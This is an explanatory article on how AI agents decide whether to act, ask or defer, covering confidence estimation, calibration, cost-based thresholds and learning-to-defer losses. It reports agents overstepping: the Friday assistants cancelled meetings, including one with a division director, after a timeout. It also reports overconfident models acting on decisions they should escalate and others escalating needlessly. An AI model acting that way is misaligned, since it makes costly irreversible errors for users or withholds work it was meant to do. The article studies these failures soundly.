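# How AI agents decide when to act alone and when to ask: uncertainty, deferral and self-set autonomy

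## What it means for an agent to decide when to defer

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, such as a calendar, a database or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. At most steps, it could act alone or involve a person. Its developers can make this choice in advance, for instance by requiring a person's approval for every payment. They can also let the agent decide case by case by estimating how likely it is to be right, so that it acts alone when the estimate is high and defers to a person when it is low.

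An agent that fails to hand over when it is wrong repeats its errors at scale, as *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an evaluation of how language models make this choice, points out. But an agent that always hands over leaves people with the work it was meant to take off them. Failing to hand over does more harm as agents gain more powers, such as the ability to make the costly bookings, database changes and irreversible commands listed in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026).

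### The choices open at each step

Oh and colleagues describe an agent's work as a loop. The agent takes an action, a user or a tool returns an observation, and both go into a record. The next action depends on that record. The state of the database is outside the record, and the agent sees only part of it, through tool calls. The full sequence of actions and observations on one task is the agent's trajectory.

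Suppose an office assistant of this kind is told to "cancel Friday's meeting with Sam". The instruction seems clear until the assistant checks the calendar and finds two such meetings, a half-hour catch-up at ten and a project review at three with six other people. The instruction could mean either, and the user, who may have forgotten one of the meetings, does not realise this.

The assistant can act by picking one of the two meetings, deleting it and letting the calendar send out the notices. It can look for more information first, for example by searching the user's mail for a recent exchange with Sam. It can ask a clarifying question ("the ten o'clock or the three o'clock?") and cancel the right meeting after the user answers. It can abstain, leaving both meetings in place and telling the user so. Or it can defer, which means passing the decision to a person or another system. Deferral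 counts as escalation when the decision goes to a human in the middle of a task, but not when it goes to a larger model.

A clarifying question and an escalation can look alike from outside, since both send someone a message. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) separates clarification from deferral by who keeps control. After a clarifying question, the agent keeps the task and could still make mistakes in the rest of it, whereas an escalation hands the task to a person. An escalation also asks more of that person. A user can answer a clarifying question in two words, but someone who takes over a calendar cancellation has to open the calendar and work out what the problem was.

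*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, lets an agent make a tool call, ask for clarification or explicitly refuse at each step. An agent that makes several tool calls and then stops without saying anything gets no credit for abstaining, even if it has done nothing harmful. That seems right for the office assistant too, because if it reads the calendar and then says nothing, the user will think the meeting has been cancelled.

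An agent can also combine asking with acting alone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that ask a busy person a question, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, keep searching for the answer themselves, and withdraw the question if they find it first.

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), another survey, ranks the options, treating abstaining as the basic response to uncertainty and a learned policy for asking questions as the most sophisticated one. That ranking may be fair as a history of the research, but it is a poor guide to any single decision. If the user has just boarded a plane, even a well-chosen question will get no answer before Friday, and the assistant may do best to leave both meetings alone.

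### Where a confidence figure comes from

An agent needs a measure of its own uncertainty to use it in choosing among these options. Confidence is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that an answer, an action or a whole task will turn out right. It matters which of these the number refers to. The assistant might be 99% confident that the calendar will accept its command to delete the ten o'clock meeting, but only 60% confident that this is the meeting the user had in mind, and only the second figure is relevant to whether it should ask. Researchers obtain such figures in four main ways.

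The simplest way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it to write a probability alongside each answer or proposed action, which researchers call verbalised confidence. The number depends on the wording of the prompt, and Lin and colleagues report that models generally give high, round figures. They also cite evidence that a model's written explanation of an answer can leave out the feature of the input that produced it. Models generate confidence figures through much the same process, so the figures may match success rates on average and still reveal little about how the model computed a particular answer.

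A second way is to read token probabilities. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. Long answers therefore score low just because they are long. Researchers often average over the length to compensate, which reduces the distortion but does not remove it. Wording also affects the score, because the model divides its probability between equivalent answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". One variant instead shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

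Sampling deals with the wording problem. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measure uncertainty over meanings instead of strings. They sample several answers to the same question, then use a second model to compare each pair and group the two answers together if each implies the other. Finally, they compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the answers are spread across them.

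Suppose the assistant's model answers "which meeting does the user mean?" ten times. Seven answers pick the morning meeting, calling it "the 10 a.m.", "the catch-up" or "the earlier one", and three pick the review. The ten strings may all differ, but they have only two meanings, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. Their entropy, −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3), is 0.88 bits, not far below the 1 bit of an even split. Ten answers for the same meeting would give 0. High entropy means low confidence, and a rule that needs a confidence figure between 0 and 1 can use the share of the largest group, here 0.7.

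*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy caught errors more consistently than token-level measures on question answering and longer texts, and recommends it as a safety check in medical work. But Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect one class of error, confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another attempt would probably give a different answer. It can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. If the assistant's model always picks the first entry in the calendar, all ten samples agree and the entropy is 0, whether or not the user wanted that entry.

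Agents add a difficulty that plain questions do not have, because two actions can be worded differently but have the same effect, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues give the examples of two different database queries that return the same result and two identical tool calls that return different results because something changed in between. Grouping actions by meaning therefore requires a task-specific definition of "the same action", which standard models for comparing sentences do not provide.

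The fourth way is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Researchers run the model on many questions with known answers, store the activations, label each of the model's answers right or wrong, and fit the classifier to predict the label. Probes have detected unanswerable questions and early signs of fabrication before either showed in the text. Most of this evidence comes from factual questions, though. Lin and colleagues found no study in their collection that tested whether a probe trained on such questions can tell good actions from bad ones in long tasks with tools.

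In practice access and cost often settle the choice of method:

| Method | Access required | Cost of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | Text output only | A few extra words |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the output tokens | Nothing beyond the run itself |
| Sampling and semantic entropy | Text output, plus a model to compare meanings | One run per sample |
| Probe | Internal activations | Very little, once somebody has trained it |

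Oh and colleagues observe that the providers of most frontier models do not consistently supply token probabilities, and that repeated sampling takes too much computation when each sample is a long series of actions. Outsiders also rarely have access to a closed model's internal activations. Developers who build agents on these models therefore often have to ask the model to rate its own confidence as a number, which is the method with the least theory behind it.

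### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence estimates can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Discrimination is how reliably the agent assigns higher confidence to tasks it completes successfully than to tasks it fails. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports give no information about which tasks it will fail. If the agent defers whenever its confidence is below a set threshold, it will do every task alone when the threshold is 70% or lower and defer every task when the threshold is higher.

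Researchers mainly use three measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

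Three invented agents show how far the measures can part company. Each faces 200 tasks and succeeds on 140.

| What the agent reports | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 99% on each task it will complete, 95% on each it will fail | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 95% on 100 tasks (95 succeed), 45% on the other 100 (45 succeed) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

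The second agent has the worst Brier score of the three, yet its reports separate its successes from its failures perfectly. A threshold of 97% would make it defer exactly the 60 tasks it is going to fail. Nobody who took its figures at face value would choose that threshold, because 95% looks safe, even though the agent fails every task for which it reports 95%. With a record of past results, however, its reports are easy to correct by relabeling 99% as 100% and 95% as 0%. This kind of correction is a standard technique, and it can make a badly calibrated signal usable if the signal discriminates well. It cannot help the agent that always reports 70%, because that agent's reports never differ. The correction also assumes that new tasks resemble the recorded ones.

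The third agent is the kind we can realistically hope for. It is calibrated, and its reports separate easier tasks from harder ones, though imperfectly. The Brier score measures both properties, so this agent scores 0.06 better than the constant one even though both have an ECE of zero.

ECE also depends on how the confidence values are binned. The second agent's ECE is 0.28 with ten equal bins, which group 95% and 99% together, and 0.29 with a separate bin for each value. The difference is trivial here, but Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method scores better.

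### Early work

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to decide predates language models by half a century. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) studied pattern-recognition systems that could refuse a case, and worked out the best rule for refusing and how errors fall as refusals rise. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) described "reject" as a third decision that expresses doubt. They gave tumour diagnosis as a case for it, because a wrong classification does serious harm and a reliable one takes scientific expertise.

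Chow's system could only decide or refuse. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) added the option of asking the user. Its example was LookOut, a calendar assistant for Microsoft Outlook. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was in a middle range, and filled in an appointment when it was higher. Users could set both thresholds. LookOut could also do part of the task, an option that discussions of deferral tend to leave out. When it could not determine a day and time, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, the assistant with two meetings could draft both cancellations and send neither.

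*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports what happened when agents of this sort were in daily use and the person did not reply. The paper uses "adjustable autonomy" to describe an agent that varies its own independence by transferring decisions to others and taking them back. For more than six months, agents named Friday rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group at the University of Southern California. In the first version, each Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to leave a decision to the user. It then waited indefinitely for the user's answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, another cancelled its user's meeting with the division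 director, and a third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

The researchers' remedy was to have the agent plan a whole sequence in advance: ask the user, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again, and only then decide alone. The agent compares sequences by expected value. For each moment when a person or agent might decide, it takes the expected quality of their decision, subtracts the harm to everyone of waiting until then, and weights the result by the probability that the decision comes at that moment. Users still wanted a say, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions.

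Friday's failures had different causes. The agent cancelled the meeting with the director because it had over-generalised from a few examples and made a bad prediction, though a rule that factored in the harm of missing a director's meeting might still have stopped it. The 50 postponements involved no bad prediction. The agent correctly applied a learned rule that didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

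The same two faults can occur separately in current systems. *Act or Escalate?* traces one to the confidence signal, finding that overconfident models carry out decisions they should hand over and underconfident ones escalate decisions they could handle. Lin and colleagues point to the other in robots that proceed despite evident uncertainty. The model may well produce a usable warning, but the part of the system that selects actions doesn't respond to it. An agent fit to set its own autonomy therefore needs both a good enough confidence signal and a sound rule for using it to choose among acting, searching, asking, abstaining and escalating.

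## Acting only above a confidence threshold

The oldest rule for using a confidence figure weighs the cost of a mistake against the cost of not deciding. Chow (1957) derived it for character-recognition machines by assigning a weight to each kind of error, to a refusal and to a correct reading. An agent that can either act or escalate needs only two costs: c_l, the labour cost of human review, and c_w, the cost of carrying out a wrong decision. A right decision costs nothing.

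Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right. Escalating costs c_l whatever p is, while acting costs (1 − p)c_w on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)c_w < c_l, or equivalently p > 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The threshold is 0.5 if an error costs twice as much as a review, 0.75 if it costs four times as much, and 0.99 if it costs a hundred times as much. If an error costs less than a review, the threshold is below zero and the agent should always act.

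The agent only needs to know whether p is above the threshold, not its exact value. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this fact to train systems that can refuse cases without estimating probabilities.

### The cost of a biased estimate

Suppose a review counts as a loss of 5 and an error as a loss of 100, so the confidence threshold for acting is 0.95. An agent that reports 0.97 confidence but has only a 0.85 chance of being right will act, with an expected loss of 15 instead of the 5 from a review. The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. An agent that reports 0.85 but has a 0.97 chance of being right will ask for a review, with a loss of 5 instead of the expected 3 from acting.

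When a bad estimate puts the agent on the wrong side of the threshold, the expected loss is c_w times the distance between the true chance of being right and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the true chance can be at most 0.05 above it but up to 0.95 below it. If c_w is 100, a needless escalation loses at most 5, while an unwarranted action can lose up to 95. Overconfidence is therefore more dangerous than underconfidence when errors are very harmful.

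*Act or Escalate?*, by Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo and Harang Ju, proves that when an agent's estimates are all off by the same amount, the effect is the same as moving its threshold. An agent with a threshold of 0.95 that overstates every probability by 0.12 acts as if the threshold were 0.83. The expected loss grows with the size of the error, whether the agent overstates or understates the probabilities.

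Even a small bias can cancel the benefit of letting the agent decide. Suppose its true chances of success are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across its tasks. Only a tenth of the tasks are above 0.95, and acting on those saves an average of 2.5 per task compared with a review. If the agent overstates its chances by 0.05, it also acts on the tenth between 0.90 and 0.95, where it loses an average of 2.5 per task. The losses cancel the savings, so the overall result is no better than sending every task to a person.

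A record of outcomes makes it easy to correct a uniform bias in confidence estimates, but the errors usually vary from one kind of case to another. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An agent's developers could similarly set one threshold for deleting files and another for sending replies.

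### What the rule assumes

Besides a calibrated p, the rule needs known costs for reviews and errors. The cost of a review is often measurable. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a threshold of this kind to content moderation, calculates it by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly pay. The cost of an error is harder to state, and it changes with the action. For example, the office assistant's user has two meetings with Sam on Friday. If asking the user costs 5 and wrongly cancelling the half-hour catch-up costs 10, a confidence of 0.7 is enough to cancel it. If wrongly cancelling the project review with six other people costs 100, the same 0.7 is far too low, so a single threshold for cancelling meetings would be wrong for at least one of the two.

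The derivation also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right only with probability q, the threshold falls to q − c_l/c_w. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives this result for an agent's last step. The rule leaves out clarifying questions, which could raise p before the agent chooses. It also covers one decision at a time, although an agent may make fifty, some of them irreversible. Lin and colleagues show that calibrated confidence at each step does not give calibrated confidence in the whole task.

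### Choosing a threshold without costs

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubted that anyone could meaningfully quantify the downsides of some decisions, such as a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver. They instead used selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold that the developer chooses by looking at the resulting error rate.

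*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes a selective classifier as having two parts, one that gives an answer and one that decides whether to accept it. Its performance is measured by coverage, the share of cases acted on, and risk, the error rate among those cases. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence signal is good, lowers risk too. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. A developer can pick a point on the curve by fixing the highest acceptable risk and acting on as many cases as possible, or by fixing coverage and accepting the risk that comes with it.

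An error rate measured on a small sample may be low by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore used an upper bound on the error rate instead of the measured rate. Their procedure sorts a set of labelled cases by confidence, tries a threshold, counts the errors above it, and computes the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with that count. If this bound is above the target, the procedure raises the threshold, and otherwise it lowers it. It repeats these steps to find the lowest threshold that meets the target.

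They tested the procedure on an image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With a target error rate of 1% and a permitted one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it, the procedure kept 79% of the test images, and the classifier was wrong on 0.92% of those. These are old results on an easy task, and the guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Still, they show how much a good confidence signal can reduce errors on the cases kept, without any improvement in the classifier.

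The choice of confidence signal also mattered on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. When the classifier answered only the 60% of images with the highest top output scores, it got about 10% of them wrong. It got more than 20% wrong when it answered the 60% whose outputs varied least as the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network.

A system that must never answer wrongly may have to refuse every case. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this requirement in the setting where a perfect classifier exists. The best strategy is to answer only when every classifier that fits the training data agrees. If there are finitely many candidate classifiers, this strategy accepts nearly every case once there is enough data. But for some common families of classifiers, there are distributions of cases on which it has to refuse everything.

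### Two models with the same accuracy and calibration

Two of the invented agents compared earlier are equally well calibrated, and each succeeds on 140 of 200 tasks. One, the constant model, reports 70% confidence on every task. The other, the varying model, reports 95% on half of the tasks and 45% on the other half. When an agent acts on only some of the tasks with the same confidence, we assume that it picks them at random. The error rates on the tasks acted on are as follows.

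| Share acted on | Constant model | Varying model | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| 70% | 30% | 19% | 0% |
| 85% | 30% | 26% | 18% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The last column shows the best possible result for a model with 70% accuracy, calculated with the formula that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses as its benchmark. A model that achieved this would rank all its successes ahead of all its failures, so it would make errors only if it acted on more than 70% of the tasks.

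If a review costs 5 and an error costs 20, the cost rule sets the threshold at 0.75. The constant model escalates all 200 tasks, for a total cost of 1,000. The varying model acts on 100 tasks, makes 5 errors and escalates the rest, for a total cost of 600. The rule gives the best available decision in both cases, and the difference of 400 comes entirely from the confidence reports.

Confidence reports that vary do not always help. If an error costs 8, the threshold is 0.375 and both models act on everything. If an error costs more than 100, both escalate everything. The varying model has a lower cost only when the threshold falls between the two confidence levels it reports, 0.45 and 0.95. Confidence has to separate correct cases from incorrect ones near the threshold that the costs imply, and a good average AUROC does not guarantee that.

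The example also shows a weakness of choosing a threshold by target error rate. The target limits the average error across accepted cases, while the cost rule applies to each case separately. With a target of 10%, the varying model could act on its 100 good tasks and 11 of the others chosen at random, each more likely to fail than to succeed, without exceeding the target.

Statisticians noticed decades ago that a forecaster can be calibrated but uninformative. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) gives the example of a forecaster who always predicts a 50% chance of rain. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had called the quality this forecaster lacks "refinement".

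A useless forecaster can even get a better calibration score than an accurate one. In a small sample, varied forecasts split the data into small groups, whose outcomes differ from the forecasts by chance, whereas a constant forecast is compared with the average outcome of the whole sample. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who reports the exact probabilities has a higher expected calibration error than one who always reports almost the same number as the base rate. A developer who chose an agent's model by calibration error alone could therefore end up with one that gives nearly the same confidence every time.

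In practice, a model can report nearly the same confidence for every answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for 292 of its 296 valid answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Any confidence threshold would treat those 292 answers the same way, whether they were right or wrong.

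Recalibration doesn't solve this. Rabanser and Papernot point out that if a correction leaves cases in the same order of confidence, the system accepts the same cases at any given acceptance rate, so the error curve doesn't change. They tested temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, it greatly improved calibration but hardly reduced the distance to a perfect ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most, because it changed the order. Recalibration still matters for the cost rule, which requires that cases reported at 0.95 confidence be correct 95% of the time.

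### The thresholds that language models already use

A language model's choices about whether to act or escalate imply a confidence threshold, though the model has no explicit one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this implied threshold in eight models from four families. They used four main datasets of recorded human decisions: whether guests cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether readers judged Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. For each case, the model made a prediction, then chose in a second turn whether to implement it or pass the case to a person.

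The prompt usually included an accuracy figure taken from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this figure to see how it changed the AI model's rate of escalation. They fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time as its implicit threshold. The last column below gives the cost ratio at which each threshold would be right, calculated from the threshold rule.

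| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line predicts that the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. The baseline prompts did not mention costs, so none of the other thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano to save money would unknowingly get an agent that behaves as if errors were five times as costly. Model size did not predict the threshold either. The numbers are rough because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, so a straight line fits them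 badly.

To infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy, the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt. If a model then escalated 30% of cases, the same share as when the prompt gave its accuracy as 85%, they took 85% as its estimate. On this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The method assumes that a model uses its own estimate in the same way as a figure in the prompt, which may not be true.

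Averages hid large errors on individual tasks. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 too high on toxic comments. Mixtral 8x7B was among the most overconfident models but also had one of the highest escalation rates, so frequent escalation is no evidence that a model estimates its own accuracy well.

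The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes the right confidence threshold 75%, and let them reason longer before deciding. The table shows the share of decisions that followed the threshold rule.

| What the researchers added | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
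| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen gained almost nothing from either change alone. With more reasoning but no costs, it predicted better but escalated less, so it acted alone too often. It needed both the costs and enough reasoning to calculate with them. GPT-5-mini, which always does some reasoning, gained from the cost ratio alone. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others, so small differences here mean little.

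### Doing the arithmetic and knowing the odds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju went further by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that subtract the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. This is the threshold rule in another form. The trained model made the right decision almost every time at cost ratios from 2 to 50, and did equally well on the film ratings, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

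Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the result fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested, hotel bookings and loans. The model still followed the same steps and got the arithmetic right, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, which made it close to the constant model.

Even 84% overstates how well the model decides, because at extreme cost ratios almost any rough confidence estimate leads to the right decision. The threshold is 50% if an error costs twice as much as a review and 98% if it costs fifty times as much, so an estimate of 80% gives the right decision in most cases at both extremes. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75% and the estimate matters. At that ratio, the model chose correctly between the two options only 48% to 68% of the time.

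The experiment thus separates two abilities that a single score for "good escalation" would combine. Training taught the model to turn a probability into a decision, and that ability carried over to new subjects, but training did not teach the model to estimate how likely it was to be right. In a loan office, a tool with a track record could supply that estimate, but no such record exists for an action like canceling Friday's meeting with Sam.

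Ordinary software can do the arithmetic just as well, so a system could ask the model only for its confidence and apply the rule outside it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried this. They offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.91, and with a penalty of 100, only above 0.99. The models still answered nearly everything. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is correct because a penalty does not affect the chance of being right. But their decisions hardly changed either, and explicitly instructing them to use their confidence in deciding made almost no difference.

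When the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using the models' stated confidence, scores rose for all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the confidence figures were useful and the models failed to use them. This is only partly convincing, because all ten still scored below zero when averaged over penalties of 10 and above, and a system that abstained on every question would have scored zero. The expected calibration error on these questions ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so the researchers were often applying the threshold to confidence figures far above the models' actual success rates.

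## Learning to defer to a particular person or system

A plain confidence threshold treats the reviewer as equally reliable on every case. Real reviewers are better at some cases than at others, and that can change which cases an agent should hand over. Suppose a person has time to review only one of these two:

| | Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.60 | 0.55 |
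| Case B | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The model is less confident about case A, so a rule based on its confidence alone would send A to the person. The expected number of correct decisions would then be 0.55 + 0.85 = 1.40. Sending B instead gives 0.60 + 0.97 = 1.57. Sending A is worse than sending neither, which gives 1.45. Case A might be a scan too blurred for anyone to read, and case B a clear scan of a rare condition that the person has treated for years.

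Learning to defer is a family of training methods that take the receiver's ability into account. Researchers call the receiver "the expert", even when it is a larger model.

### When to hand a case over

Madras and colleagues introduced the problem in 2018, with a training loss that included the human expert's errors. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) reported in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that minimising that loss did not guarantee the best division of work. They worked out that the system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right on the case.

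If a review has a cost, the expert has to be better by enough to pay for it. With c as the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, the system should defer when

P(expert right on this case) − c > P(model right on this case).

If the expert's chance of being right is q on every case, the rule is again a fixed threshold, q − c, and the model should send its least confident cases. When the expert's chance varies and time is short, the cases with the largest gain should go first. In the example, the gain is 0.12 for B and −0.05 for A.

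Both probabilities depend on the information available to the model, but the expert may know more. A doctor may have examined the patient, and the user with two Friday meetings may remember which one they meant. The model doesn't need that extra information, only an estimate of how often the expert is right on cases that look like this one.

### Training the model and the deferral rule together

The obvious way to apply the rule is to train a classifier and a second model that predicts when the expert is right, then compare the two confidence estimates on each new case. Raghu and colleagues proposed this in 2019. It works if both estimates are good, but the classifier learns nothing about where the expert is strong.

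Mozannar and Sontag show why that matters with an invented example, in which the classifier can only separate two classes with a straight line. The cases fall into two groups. No straight line separates the classes in the larger group, but the expert always classifies those cases correctly. In the smaller group, a straight line is enough. A classifier trained on all the cases has to fit both groups with one line and probably fails on both. If the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together, the rule can send the larger group to the expert, and the classifier only has to fit the smaller one.

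Joint training helps most when data or model capacity is limited. With enough data, a model that could represent any function should give the same answers whether or not an expert is available.

To train both parts at once, Mozannar and Sontag add one output to an ordinary classifier. A classifier usually has one output per possible answer, and converts the outputs into shares that add up to 1. The extra output means "defer", and the system defers when its share is the largest. Training requires cases with both the right answer and the expert's answer on record. The loss for each case is

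−log(share of the right answer) − e × log(share of "defer"),

where e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The first term is the standard loss for training classifiers, and it falls as the right answer's share rises. The second term falls as the share of "defer" rises, but it applies only when the expert was right. On a case that the expert got wrong, training therefore pushes only towards the right answer. On a case that the expert got right, it pushes towards both, and the balance over many similar cases settles the outcome.

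Suppose there are two possible answers and many cases like B. The loss is lowest when the shares of the better answer, the other answer and "defer" are in the ratio 0.85 to 0.15 to 0.97. Scaled to sum to 1, the shares are 0.43, 0.08 and 0.49. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system defers. For cases like A, the shares are 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35, so the system gives the better answer. Minimizing the loss therefore reproduces the optimal rule without anyone programming the comparison.

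These shares are not confidence figures, but dividing them by one minus the share of "defer" recovers the original 0.85 and 0.97. However, an imperfectly trained network can give "defer" a share of 0.6, which would imply an expert who is right 150% of the time. In 2022, Verma and Nalisnick proposed instead training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each answer and for "defer".

### What consistency guarantees

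Learning to defer aims to minimise the number of wrong final decisions. This number changes in jumps as the network's weights change, so the usual training methods cannot reduce it directly. They instead minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the number of wrong final decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's loss was the first Bayes-consistent surrogate for learning to defer.

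A real model can represent only some functions, though. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed a problem that a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together solve without error, but none of the earlier methods found a good pair. These methods lacked realizable consistency, the guarantee that if some system in the chosen family makes no errors, minimising the surrogate loss within that family also produces one that makes none.

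The 2020 loss can be high even when the system is right to defer. Suppose the expert is right on a case, and the system gives "defer" a share of 0.98 and the right answer only 0.01. The final decision will be correct, but the loss is 4.6 because its first term still penalizes the low share given to the right answer. An even split between the right answer and "defer" would reduce the loss to 1.4. Training therefore uses the classifier's limited capacity on cases that the expert would have handled anyway. Mozannar and Sontag had proposed a partial remedy, an adjustable weight that reduces the first term on cases the expert gets right.

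Mozannar and colleagues replaced the two terms with one:

−2 log(share of the right answer + e × share of "defer").

On a case that the expert gets right, either option now counts as success, and the loss in the example falls to 0.02. They proved that this loss has realizable consistency for a broad class of models, but could not determine whether it was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is (*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, 2024). They also found losses that keep both guarantees when deferral has drawbacks besides the expert's errors, such as the price of running a larger model.

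Neither guarantee means that training will succeed, because consistency describes the minimum of the loss, which an algorithm may never reach. Mozannar and colleagues proved that even when a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They also gave an exact method for linear models, but it is practical only for moderately sized problems.

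### Several experts

With several experts, the agent compares each one's chance of being right, minus a penalty for asking. Suppose that on case B a larger model is right with probability 0.93 and has a penalty of 0.02, while the person is right with probability 0.97 and has a penalty of 0.10. The net values are 0.85 for the agent, 0.91 for the larger model and 0.87 for the person, so the agent should defer to the larger model even though the person is more accurate.

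Researchers have extended the surrogate losses to this setting by giving each expert its own "defer" output. In 2023, Mao and colleagues proposed training in two stages, first the predictor and then the deferral rule. This suits developers who build on a finished language model and can't retrain it. However, the two-stage method has a weaker guarantee. Mao, Mohri and Zhong note that its losses have realizable consistency when the penalty for deferring is constant, but not when it depends on the expert's errors.

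### Objections from practice

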